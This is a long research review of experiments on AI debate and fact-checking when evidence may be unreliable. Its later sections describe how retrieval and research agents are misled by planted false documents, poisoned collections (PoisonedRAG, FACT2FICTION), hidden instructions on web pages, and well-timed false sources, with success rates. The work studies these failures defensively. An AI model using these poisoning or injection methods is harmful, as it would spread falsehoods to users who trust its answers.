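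In every task with a shared text, that text was also honest evidence about the answer. The stories were the final authority on their own events, and experts had written the GPQA explanations to explain the correct answer. BoolQ comes closer to ordinary fact-checking, since Wikipedia can be wrong about the world, but the debaters still had a single article and no competing source. The researchers varied the debaters, the judges and the number of rounds but not the reliability of the evidence, so their accuracy figures don't measure how well judges would cope with an unreliable source.

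Khan and colleagues recognise that, without verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge could not find out. They expect useful forms of debate to rely on evidence such as quotations from trusted sources. However, the false hospital page is itself invented, and a debater can quote it exactly.

The original experiments did not test how judges handle such a case, but a small change to the design would. Researchers could write a second version of each story with a different ending, give both versions to both debaters, and let the program verify quotations from either. An honest debater could then answer a verified but false quotation only by persuading the judge that it came from the altered version.

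### Debates with nothing to quote

Kenton and colleagues ran debates without a shared article, which offer another way to see what the text contributed. These debates used five text-only tasks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, logic and common misconceptions. The judge saw everything the debaters saw, and the instructions for these tasks included nothing about quoting passages.

Debate still beat consultancy, but its advantage over the judge answering alone mostly disappeared. Debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037) and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B did worse with debate than alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself.

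The researchers also examined 24 wrong verdicts by Gemini 1.5 Pro. In 11 of the 12 from the logic task, the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater correctly pointed out the flaw in the winner's case. The 12 on common misconceptions had more varied causes, and half involved ambiguous questions. One case was impossible to decide without verified information from outside the debate, so a source would have helped if the judge had reason to trust it.

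Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposing statements on questions such as whether a commercial market for supersonic aircraft existed in the 1970s. Each debate had three turns of up to 100 words each. The instructions gave the debaters no source text, search tool or way to quote. A debater could have named a report from memory, but no program would have checked that the report existed. The debater with the false statement had to keep its whole argument consistent with a false view of the wider topic, even where this contradicted the model's own knowledge.

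Human judges improved from 41.3% correct before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028), while accuracy in consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement is encouraging but modest. Of the 92 people in the debate group, 38 were correct before the debate and 53 after it, and pure guessing would produce at least 53 correct answers about 9% of the time. The debate group also started below 50%, so some of its rise could have come from people becoming unsure and guessing again. The consultancy group started slightly above 50%, so guessing would not be expected to raise its accuracy.

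Carro and colleagues wrote the true and false statements themselves, and no specialists in the topics checked them. So they, too, treated the right answer as known, although the judge had no text that settled it.

Model judges showed no consistent gain. Without any belief assigned to them in advance, most already knew many of the answers:

| Judge | Before the debate | After it | Statistically significant? |
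|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

When the researchers instructed half the judges to hold a false general belief, accuracy before debate fell to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but left that of several other models almost unchanged. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps more when it supplies information the judge lacks than when it has to overturn the judge's existing belief. That would explain why model judges benefited so much from debates about hidden stories, since they began with no information or opinions about them.

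*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a more specific account of when debate helps as a training signal. One model solved a programming or visual logic problem, and a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker judge, shown the problem and the solution, decided whether the solution was correct. Because the critic could agree, neither model had to defend a position it judged false.

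Elasky and colleagues found that debate improved the judge's verdicts more than consultancy did in three of five pairings of models, mainly because judges stopped approving wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and judges checked less once a critic had spoken, treating its disagreement as evidence in itself. Removing the later rounds made no measurable difference, consistent with the results on reading comprehension. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

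Both conditions are harder to meet when the dispute is about a source. A critic can show that a program is wrong by giving an input on which it fails, and the judge can work through that input. If a critic claims that a clinic's website is unreliable, the judge has no such test and has to go back to other sources.

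## Experiments in which debaters cite web sources

In the experiments with a shared text, every quotation came from a document that was reliable evidence about the answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead gave debaters web pages, some of which contained misinformation. The claims were about COVID-19, so many judges already had firm opinions.

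### The COVID-19 debates

The claims came from CheckCOVID, a dataset in which experts labelled claims true or false by checking them against scientific journal articles. GPT-4o picked out claims that were specific, unlikely to go out of date and believable whether true or false, and the researchers then chose 121 by hand. One was that pregnant women with the virus are at increased risk of severe illness, and another was that hydroxychloroquine consistently improves the outlook for hospital patients.

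The researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

The judge began each session by answering true or false and rating their confidence from 0 to 100. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question them after each round. In a consultancy, one copy argued for an answer the researchers assigned at random. The judge then answered again. The researchers kept 448 sessions of each kind, which lasted about 11 minutes on average.

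For every claim, the researchers took the top 15 Google results and built a pool of pages that the debaters could cite, with factual pages supporting the right answer and misinformation pages supporting the wrong one. Factual pages were easy to find, but to find misinformation the researchers often had to search unreliable sites directly or look further down the results. They reminded the debaters that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". The judges could not open any of the sources and had to rely on what the debaters told them.

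### From a web page to an argument

Rahman and colleagues instructed the debaters to mark important evidence with a tag called v_evidence and to give the page's address. They based their instructions partly on those of Khan and colleagues, whose program compared each tagged quotation with the story. Rahman and colleagues describe no such program, and as far as their account shows, nobody checked the tagged words.

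In some versions of the experiment, the judge was a model with a persona copied from one of the human participants. The researchers told these judges to treat evidence as verified if it had both a tag and a web address. A debater could meet that standard by inventing a sentence and attaching any address from the pool.

Debaters often tagged summaries rather than quotations. In the persona versions, the researchers told them to use their own words, tag only a key insight of five to ten words, and avoid copying large chunks of text. A string match would have rejected many honest summaries written this way.

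A stricter check would also have needed the original pages, because the debaters worked from search snippets that GPT-4o had expanded to provide enough material to cite. Rahman and colleagues say they took care to keep the expansions faithful to the sources, but report no error rate. A statement on a web page could therefore pass through GPT-4o twice before it reached the judge, once when the model expanded the snippet and again when a debater paraphrased the expansion.

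The judges did not know whether a cited page was reliable or whether it contained what the debater attributed to it. The experiment measured how well people judge a claim when they can hear models describe web evidence but cannot inspect it themselves.

### Accuracy before and after

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
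| Mainstream views | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |

Judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy (p < 0.01). The difference was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and a statistically insignificant 4.7 points for sceptics (p = 0.2).

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups, so these figures don't show that it works better on people with mainstream views. Its advantage over consultancy differed between the groups because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. That difference is uncertain, because a test of whether debate's advantage depended on the judge's prior beliefs fell short of significance (p = 0.13).

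Consultants had a strong influence on the verdict. Combining the subgroups that Rahman and colleagues report shows that judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer and 37% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. Judges who started with the right answer and met a consultant arguing for the wrong one gave up the right answer in 71 of 140 sessions. The consultants could cite web pages in all these sessions, so citations alone gave the judges little protection.

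Having an opposing debater mainly helped judges keep a correct answer. Judges who started out correct but with low confidence switched to the wrong answer in 11.8% of debates and 40.7% of consultancies. For judges who started out correct and highly confident, the rates were 13.1% and 26.7%. Judges who started out wrong corrected themselves at similar rates in both conditions, with no significant difference at any confidence level.

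Debate also brought judges' confidence closer to their accuracy. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. The judges' score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 in debates. In consultancies it worsened from 0.266 to 0.335, further above the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

The comparison between debate and consultancy has a serious weakness. All 68 judges did the consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore a more careful group, and they had already practised on an average of six or seven claims. Their accuracy before the debates was only 1.8 points higher, so they probably did not know much more about COVID-19. But careful and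 practised people may judge any argument better. Comparing the debates with the same 51 people's consultancies would remove the effect of selection, though not of practice.

The rise from 63.2% to 70.1% avoids this problem because both figures come from the same debate judges. However, it does not show that they needed a debate. Reading the source pages for 11 minutes, or reading one neutral summary of them, might have produced the same gain, but the researchers had no comparison group that did either.

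Model judges with personas did better than people, scoring 78.5% when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%, about the same as the human judges. The researchers told the model judges to consider how credible the cited sources were, but these judges saw only each source's address and the debater's description of it. The personas contained demographic details and opinions about COVID-19 but nothing about websites, so it is hard to attribute the higher scores to better judgement of sources.

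### How the debaters argued about sources

Rahman and colleagues print eight debates in full, two with human judges and six with model judges. No debater in these eight questions whether the opponent's source is trustworthy. They argue instead about what a claim means, whether a study is relevant and how much it proves.

These transcripts can't show how common attacks on sources were in all 448 debates, because the researchers chose them as illustrations. A broader analysis didn't count such attacks separately. Two models looked for persuasion strategies in the arguments and found the use of conflicting evidence in about two thirds of the debates and "critical thinking" in about a quarter. The "critical thinking" category would include attacks on sources, but it also covers encouraging someone to question the logic or evidence behind a belief.

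The instructions may have discouraged debaters from challenging the reliability of sources. Debaters earned credit for exposing logical flaws, and the researchers told them to point out claims made without evidence, but didn't tell them to ask who published a page or why.

Another explanation is that the side with the wrong answer often cited good sources. One debate concerned the false claim that children have a significantly high risk of complications from the virus. The debater defending it cited the Cleveland Clinic, the Mayo Clinic and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and stressed a rare inflammatory syndrome and the danger to children with other illnesses. Its opponent cited the same Mayo Clinic page to show that only 1.5% of infected children needed hospital treatment. The model judge, which had a sceptical persona, decided that the claim was true. Even rating the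 sources perfectly could not have prevented this mistake, because both sides relied on the same ones.

In other cases, a debater's wording hid where the information came from. One debater attributed a finding about antibodies to Cardiff Metropolitan University but cited a page on a site called Verify Diagnostics. A consultant arguing that nobody had shown air conditioning to carry the virus said that "studies" had found viral material in ventilation systems without linking it to any infection. It cited what appears to be the blog of a heating and cooling company, which would have an obvious interest in telling customers that their air conditioning is safe. The judge went from 75% confident that the claim about air conditioning was true to 100% confident that it was false, and wrote, "I agree with AI". An opponent could have pointed out the conflict of interest, as one could with the vitamin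 clinic in the tick-bite example.

Sometimes the judge needed to see the cited page itself. In a debate about Facebook groups, one debater said that a study in *Nature* did not compare the sizes of pro-vaccine and anti-vaccine clusters. The other said that the same study found the anti-vaccine clusters to be "numerically smaller". A verified verbatim quotation of the relevant sentence would have settled the matter, because the debaters disagreed about the study's contents, not its reliability.

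The clearest failure comes from a debate in which the models had no web access and cited publications from memory. They debated the true claim that most coronaviruses are more common in winter. The debater arguing against it claimed that a 2016 review in the journal *Emerging Infectious Diseases* covered SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. That virus emerged in late 2019, as the same debater had mentioned in its opening argument. The opponent did not notice the error, and the model judge decided that the claim about coronaviruses was false. A search for the review would have shown that it did not exist or did not cover the virus.

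The transcripts also contain a successful counter-quote. A debater arguing against the claim that most patients who recover from the virus make antibodies cited a study in which 94% of patients had higher antibody levels than uninfected people. The debater stressed that a few patients had no antibodies that the test could detect. The opponent replied that 94% is most patients, and the judge, who had first thought the claim was false, decided it was true. As with the salvage captain's radio message, both sides accepted the source, and the reply only had to show that the first debater had drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

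One of the judgments recorded as a mistake may have been correct. CheckCOVID labels as false the claim that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure. In the debate, one side cited figures from the British blood service, which found that 43% of male donors and 29% of female donors had plasma with enough antibodies for a trial. The other side conceded that men may produce more antibodies at first but argued that women keep theirs for longer. The judge switched from false to true, which counted as an error even though the change was reasonable on the evidence presented. In debates about a science-fiction story, the text settles such questions, but on the web a label taken from one set of journal articles can conflict with other credible evidence. Such conflicts may explain part of the judges' 30% error rate.

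### What the experiment can say about unreliable pages

The result is encouraging for debate on contested subjects, because people reached better verdicts after debates even when both sides had access to false pages. The result does not show that judges can tell good sources from bad ones, because the researchers did not compare debates in which the wrong side cited misinformation with debates in which it cited the Mayo Clinic. They also did not vary the share of false pages in the pool.

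The pool of web pages may have favoured the right answer. Factual pages were plentiful, so the debater with the right answer had more to cite, while the other often had to overstate what respectable pages said. A judge could do fairly well by choosing the side with more specific evidence, without considering who published it. The same judge would do badly on a subject where false pages outnumber accurate ones, such as a little-known, unstudied supplement that dozens of shops promote.

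Rahman and colleagues have released their data, which should allow a better test. Someone could classify the cited pages as factual or misinformation and compare how often judges chose the wrong answer in each case. If judges chose the wrong answer less often when it relied on poor sources, that would suggest they had noticed something about the sources. If not, the benefit of debate probably came from something else.

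### Debaters who search as they argue

A debater with a fixed pool of sources cannot look for a page that answers an unexpected objection. In *Tool-MAD*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) built a fact-checking system in which the debaters search again in every round. One debater searches a stored collection of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the live web. Each receives the three documents that best match its query.

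The debaters choose their own positions instead of defending assigned sides. In the first round, each reads its own documents and decides whether they support the claim, refute it or leave it undecided. In later rounds, each sees the other's previous answer, chooses a new query or keeps its old one, and answers again. If both give the same answer and their scores are high enough, the system returns that answer without consulting a judge. Otherwise, after the last round, a judge reads the whole exchange, including the retrieved documents, and decides.

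This judge is better placed than the people in the COVID-19 study, since it can compare a debater's statement with the text behind it. It also receives two scores for each debater. The first, called faithfulness, measures how much of the answer follows from the retrieved documents. A model splits the answer into separate statements and checks each one, so that

faithfulness = statements that the documents support / all statements in the answer.

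The second score, answer relevance, measures whether the answer addresses the question. A model reads the answer and writes several questions that the answer could be responding to. The system then averages their similarity to the original question. An answer needs at least 0.7 for faithfulness and 0.8 for relevance. Jeong and colleagues chose these minimums from the distribution of scores. They did not set the faithfulness minimum higher because that would have rejected many reasonable answers and prolonged the debates.

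The two scores measure support and relevance, but not reliability. Suppose the debater with web access finds the false hospital page about tick bites. The debater answers that the hospital recommends vitamin C, that a single dose within an hour prevents Lyme disease, and that the claim is therefore correct. All three statements follow from the page, so the answer scores 1.

A more careful debater might find the same page and answer differently:

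1. The page recommends vitamin C.
2. The real hospital does not link to this page.
3. No trial has shown that the treatment works.

This answer scores 0.33 and fails if its three documents support only the first statement. That score would be right if the debater had invented the other two statements, but it would be the same if the debater knew from its training that they were true. Faithfulness discourages models from making things up, but also from doubting a document because of anything outside it.

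The careful debater can still recover by searching for the missing evidence in the next round. Repeated searching helps here because evidence about a source is often on a different page from the source's claim. However, the researchers designed the new searches to respond to the other debater's arguments, and the instruction they print for choosing a query doesn't mention investigating a publisher. The instruction includes a reminder that the goal is to agree on an accurate answer, which could also lead the debater to give way to a confident opponent.

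Using two different collections is also sensible. The false hospital page would not be in the stored Wikipedia articles, so the two debaters would probably disagree and the system would continue. But the collections are not fully independent, since many websites copy Wikipedia, which in turn cites many websites.

On four fact-checking benchmarks, Tool-MAD was up to 5.5% more accurate than MADKE, a debate system that retrieves documents once before the discussion begins, and up to 35.5% more accurate than MAD, an earlier debate system. The comparison with MADKE is more informative because both systems use outside documents. It suggests that searching during the debate helps somewhat when the benchmark's answers are right and nobody has tried to manipulate the search results.

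Another way to organise such a debate is to give each document its own advocate. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), by Han Wang, Archiki Prasad and colleagues, describes a system called MADAM-RAG that does this. Each model reads one retrieved document and answers from it. Another model combines the answers and can keep several if the question is ambiguous, and the advocates can then revise theirs. This stops a long or prominent document from outweighing the others. However, ten copies of the vitamin clinic's page would receive ten advocates unless the system recognised them as copies. The researchers found that MADAM-RAG improved on ordinary retrieval but still struggled when the documents were unevenly divided between answers or contained more misinformation.

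### Quoting a video that may be a scam

Debaters in these systems cite a web page as evidence that what it says is true. A quotation can also be used to show what someone said, whether or not it was true. *Beyond Risk Cues* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses quotations this way. Its system, ScamCourt, decides whether a YouTube video promotes a scam. If a video promises a guaranteed daily profit, the prosecution quotes the promise because it is probably false.

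One model argues both prosecution and defence, making an opening argument and then a rebuttal in each role. Before the judge sees the exchange, a program checks the citations. A quotation passes if it appears as one unbroken excerpt in the video's title, description or speech transcript. A reference to an image passes if it gives the number of a frame that the debaters received. The program does not check that the frame shows what the debater claims, but the judge, another trained model, has twelve frames and all the text, so it can check this itself.

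For videos in other languages, the transcript is an English translation by Whisper, a speech recognition model, so the program compares quotations with the translation.

Wang and colleagues state that the check establishes where a citation came from, and the judge decides whether it justifies the conclusion. One of their examples, a video about the investment scheme BitConnect titled "Is Bitconnect a scam?", shows why both steps are necessary. The defence cited the title and description to argue that the video was an investigation. The prosecution replied that the description invited viewers to join through the speaker's link and that the screen showed an offer of daily profit. All 12 citations passed the check. The judge decided that the video was a scam, whereas GPT-6.1-sol and the largest Qwen model in the test had classified it as a warning about scams.

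The person who uploaded this video also wrote the title that the defence used. Any system that examines material from a suspect has this problem. A scammer who knew how ScamCourt worked could add warnings and disclaimers to a video, and the program would verify them all. The prosecution would then have to show from the rest of the video that the disclaimers were insincere.

### What the debate added

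Wang and colleagues tested the system on 1,324 videos. Of the 888 harmless ones, 543 contained something that might suggest a scam, such as a gift card offer. The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time. The table gives the results for the version built on Qwen3-VL, a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Version | Accuracy | False alarms on the 543 look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 93.4% | 4.4% |
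| No debate when judging a video | 93.3% | 6.1% |
| No debate in training either | 92.7% | 7.6% |
| No training at all | 82.3% | 34.8% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on labelled videos, which raised accuracy by 10.4 points. Training the judge on debates added 0.6 points. Holding a debate about each new video added only 0.1 points, although it reduced false alarms on the look-alikes from about 33 to 24. A company with limited computing power might reasonably train its judge on debates but skip the debates about new videos.

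Although the complete system was more accurate than the same model trained without debates, it missed about 9 more of the 436 scams while raising about 17 fewer false alarms across all the harmless videos. A missed scam can cost a viewer their savings, so this is not obviously a good trade. A second version, built on the 9-billion-parameter GLM-4.1V, caught more scams and raised slightly fewer false alarms, which suggests that debate does not inevitably lead to more missed scams.

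Without training, debate did little to help models tell scam videos from harmless ones. It lowered the accuracy of the small Qwen model from 82.3% to 80.9% and that of the small GLM model from 83.8% to 79.2%. Accuracy also fell for four of six larger models and rose by no more than 0.2 points for the other two. Debate did help most of the larger models identify the specific kind of scam or harmless video, perhaps because the two sides had to explain how the offer worked.

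A separate test measured how easily genuine evidence could mislead a judge. GPT-5.5 wrote three arguments for the wrong answer about each video, using only real quotations and frames, and another model picked the most convincing one. The researchers then counted how many correct decisions a judge changed to wrong ones after reading the argument.

| Judge | Misleading argument alone | Both sides in full |
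|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen, no training | 8.5% | 4.1% |
| Small Qwen, ordinary training | 12.9% | 3.3% |
| Small Qwen, complete ScamCourt | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Small GLM, no training | 57.6% | 10.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Claude-Opus-5.5 | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Ordinary training made the small Qwen model more accurate but also easier to mislead with a one-sided argument. A judge's accuracy on undisputed material is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will handle a skilled advocate. Hearing the other side greatly helped the judges that were most easily misled, but did not help the two that were hardest to mislead. The test does not show how much of the benefit came from rebuttals, because judges received the other side's opening argument at the same time.

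ScamCourt's low figures warrant some caution because its judge was trained on arguments that GPT-5.5 wrote about other videos, and the same model wrote the misleading arguments in the test. The judge with ordinary training was not trained on such arguments. Arguments written by a human scammer or a different model might differ more from those in ScamCourt's training data.

All the ablations reported with these results keep the citation check, so they do not show how much it contributes. Its value probably depends on how often the debaters would otherwise misquote. The judge also has the original text and frames, so it could catch some false quotations without a label.

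A harder problem is that everyone involved looks only at the video. GPT-5.5 drafted the reference labels from the images and text, and people checked them using the same material and a guide based on YouTube's policies. Nobody had to establish whether the company existed or whether investors got their money back. If a video promoting a fraud looked like an ordinary advertisement, the reviewers could have labelled it harmless, and a judge that agreed would have counted as correct. To show that the offer was dishonest, the prosecution would need to cite a source outside the video, such as a regulator's warning, and the judge would then have to decide whether to trust it.

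## Experiments with false documents in the search results

In the COVID-19 debates, the false pages were already on the web, and the researchers didn't vary how many there were. Other researchers have added false documents to the search results. Because they know which document is false and can run the same question without it, they can measure how much it worsens the answer.

Most of these experiments test a single model or research agent (a program that plans its own searches, reads pages and writes a report), with no opposing debater. They are still relevant to debate, because a model could quote the false sentences exactly and every quotation would pass the string match.

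### Planted documents, hidden instructions and poor pages

A planted document is one that somebody writes or alters so that a retrieval system will find it and repeat its false content, like the false hospital page about tick bites. Planting one requires no access to the model.

A hidden instruction is text addressed to the model, such as an order to ignore the user and transfer money. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a measurement of real web pages in which most such instructions were invisible to human readers. A planted document usually looks like any other page. The survey adds that a site can show false text to research agents only, so a person who follows the citation finds a harmless page. A saved copy of what the model read would show the false text.

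*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) uses two imaginary ticket sellers to show why the distinction between commands and claims matters for defence. One tells the reader to ignore cheaper competitors, and a filter can look for that command. The other promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. This claim is an attack only if the seller is lying, which a filter cannot determine from the wording.

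An honest but poor page comes from someone who may be careless, out of date or wrong, but who has not adapted the page to get past a defence or published ten copies of it. Results from such pages may therefore understate what a determined liar could do.

### Poisoned collections and fact-checking systems

PoisonedRAG, released in 2024 by Wei Zou and colleagues, was an early demonstration of an attack on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system answers from retrieved documents. According to *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), it showed that a small amount of false text in a collection could reliably make a system give an answer the attacker had chosen. The systems it fooled were simple ones that searched with the user's question and answered from the results.

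More elaborate systems split a claim into smaller questions and search for each. One claim in the new study was that the actor Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. A system that searches for where the letter was first published can find that it came from Scoopertino, a satirical website. False passages about the letter's contents do not interfere with this check on its source.

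The researchers attacked two such systems, DEFAME and InFact, and a simple one that searched once. They used claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged, each with a collection of about 820 documents. For each system, they kept only the claims it got right before the attack, which left between 265 and 274. The table shows how often each system reversed its verdict after the researchers added false material equal to 1% of the collection, or about eight items per claim.

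| Material added | Simple system | DEFAME | InFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to return a chosen verdict | 34.7% | 19.3% | 16.1% |
| PoisonedRAG's false passages | 42.4% | 33.5% | 35.8% |
| False passages aimed at the smaller questions | 43.4% | 42.4% | 46.0% |

Splitting the claim into smaller questions gave some protection against PoisonedRAG, but about a third of the verdicts still flipped. The protection disappeared when the false passages addressed those smaller questions. Instructions were less effective as an attack than PoisonedRAG's passages on all three systems, partly because a search for evidence is less likely to return text that doesn't resemble evidence.

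Rewording the claim before checking it helped little. A filter that removed clusters of unusually similar passages worked better. On DEFAME, it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 33.5% to 10.0%, but the newer attack still succeeded 26.0% of the time. When every wrong verdict is counted, including "not enough evidence", the newer attack still made 47.2% of the answers wrong. Genuine news reports of the same event also resemble one another, so such a filter could remove good evidence. Looking for clumsy prose didn't help, because the false passages read about as smoothly as the genuine ones.

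### Poor pages that nobody planted

Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, used real posts instead of fabricated ones. They collected 2,648 statements by US presidential candidates that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated and searched the discussion site Reddit for posts about each. All eight models they tested were less accurate with retrieved posts than without any, even though the instructions warned that the posts might be irrelevant or wrong. Four of the eight are shown here.

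| Model | No posts | One retrieved post | Five retrieved posts | Only "misleading" posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 33.4% |

Accuracy in the last column is low partly because of how the researchers chose the posts. They labelled a post misleading if GPT-4 gave the wrong verdict when shown only that post. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash mostly agreed with GPT-4's labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.79 and 0.65), so they do not just reflect a quirk of that model.

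The results in the middle columns do not depend on the labels, but the systems could search only Reddit. Retrieval might have helped if they could also have found newspapers and official statistics. The models may also have memorized some of PolitiFact's published verdicts, which would raise their scores when they are given no posts.

Even posts that contained no lies could cause errors. In one case a model treated a user's opinion as a fact. In another it used a post about the start of the pandemic to judge a statement about 2010. Four people tried 64 of the items. The two who knew little about politics did better with the posts than without them, and the two experts did about equally well either way. Their results suggest that careful reading could resolve many of these cases, though four people are too few to establish how accurate humans are.

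Zeng and colleagues also tried Corrective RAG, a system designed to recover from bad search results. Its accuracy was 37.2%, compared with 50.6% for the same model family without documents. Corrective RAG scores documents for relevance and searches the web when the scores are low. But a misleading post can be relevant, and the extra web pages often added more noise.

### One false page among true ones

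Two experiments from 2026 kept all the true evidence in place and added a single false document.

*DRNOISE* (2026) describes 100 tasks built on business records. In one, an agent must identify the supplier that held a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No true document names the supplier, so the agent has to combine certificates with delivery records, and two separate sets of records lead to the same answer. The researchers then added an ordinary-looking trade review that names the wrong company.

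In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) generated four imaginary worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, so that models could not answer from memory. They placed one false article at the top of the first search results.

| Model | Test | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Business records | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Business records | 88.7% | 1.0% |
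| MiMo v2.5 | Business records | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Business records | 81.7% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5 | Imaginary web | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | Imaginary web | 48.4% | 16.7% |

The agents failed even though true evidence was available. In every business task, GPT-5.4 retrieved the false summary and at least one true record. With the false summary present, it searched 4.5 times on average, down from 7.1 without it, and collected a complete set of records in 16 tasks, down from 45. When the researchers gave it all the records at once, it answered 100 tasks correctly without the summary and 91 with it. GPT-5.4 could usually resolve the conflict when it had the records, but it tended to stop searching once it found a page with a ready answer. On the imaginary web, GPT-5 searched about as much as before and remained confident in its wrong answers.

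One variation comes close to testing a counter-quote. *DRNOISE* replaced one set of records with a report that stated the true answer outright, and GPT-5.4's score with the false summary present rose from 12 to 63 out of 100. The model still adopted the false answer in 29 of the 81 tasks it had solved without a false document. An opposing debater could supply a statement like the one in the report, but would first have to find the records and combine them.

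The business tasks favoured the false article more than the web would, since a false summary on the web usually competes with some true ones. A busy person might also trust a trade review over a pile of delivery records. Shah and Ozgur tested people, who scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. The sample was small, and the participants knew that the world was artificial, which may have made them more careful. The invented websites also had no reputation outside the experiment, so the test shows whether a model looks for a second source but not whether it can recognise a publisher with a good record.

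### What makes a false page persuasive

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, studied long reports instead of short answers. They wrote false documents for 100 research tasks and counted only reports that presented the false conclusion as their own. Across two open-source research agents, each run with three models, one false document raised the average rate of such reports from 0% to 54.7%. Adding more documents had little further effect, and the rate peaked at 61.0% with three.

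With three documents, conclusions attributed to highly authoritative institutions got into 61.0% of reports, compared with 46.2% for those attributed to obscure ones. Style made a larger difference, with success rates of 61.0% for documents written like academic papers, 53.0% for blogs, 44.0% for news articles and 37.5% for social media posts. In the business tasks, GPT-5.4 also followed an anonymous forum post less often (54%) than a trade review (84%) or an official audit report (83%). The agents respond to signs of reliability, but the signs in these tests were a name and a writing style, and anyone writing a false page can choose both.

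Zhu and colleagues found that the order of search results had little effect on whether research agents adopted false conclusions. Moving the false documents from the front of the list to the back lowered adoption only from 66.2% to 64.5%. This gives little support to Shah and Ozgur's suspicion that models rely too heavily on the first results. Timing made a much larger difference. Agents adopted 40.5% of the false conclusions they encountered at the start of their research and 85.5% of those that arrived just before they wrote the report, when they had no searches left. A debater would gain the same advantage by saving a false source for the last round.

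Zhu and colleagues kept a false document only if five models with search tools had each judged it misleading when asked directly. Three of those models then ran the agents, which still adopted many of the documents' conclusions. In the middle of a long task, the models apparently did not check whether the documents were misleading.

Telling agents to verify evidence helps somewhat. Without any defence, one agent adopted the false document's claims 60% to 76% of the time, depending on the model. An instruction to verify evidence reduced this to 37% to 57%. When a second agent checked the finished report claim by claim instead, the range was 20% to 58%, and with both defences it was 15% to 62%. The checking agent searched the same contaminated results, so it could find the false document again and accept it. In the business tasks, general advice to verify raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28.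 Advice to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to 67, but whoever wrote that advice already knew what form the false document would take.

Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one false document and in 54% when given three. The researchers could not alter the commercial product's web search, so they supplied the documents through its interface for local sources. The product may weight these files more heavily than pages it finds on the web.

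*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 300 cases by inserting one unreliable page into genuine search results. The cases covered misinformation, advertising, bias and hidden instructions, and misinformation that was hard to check did the most harm. GPT-4.1-mini had the highest failure rate, 90.5%, in a set-up that simply gave the model the results of one search. Reminding models that sources might be unreliable offered limited protection. The researchers kept only cases in which a baseline agent had already failed, so these rates apply to questions already known to cause failures.

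### Giving the model a warning

The largest improvements come from an experiment in which the model did not have to find anything itself. Schlichtkrull created 60 scenarios, ten each about charity, finance, health care, law, politics and useless products. Claude 4 Opus drafted them and he edited them by hand. Each model received a user's task and a document supposedly found while researching it, and had to answer yes or no on whether to pass the information on. One document advertised an investment returning 8 to 12% a month, which would at least double an investor's money within a year.

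In some conditions the prompt also contained a sentence refuting the document, a critical description of its source, or both. The averages below are calculated from the published results for the 19 models.

| What the model received | False documents passed on, lowest to highest model | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The document alone | 61.7% to 98.3% | 88% |
| With a fact-check | 3.3% to 76.7% | 39% |
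| With a source warning | 0% to 50.0% | 15% |
| With both | 0% to 31.7% | 5% |

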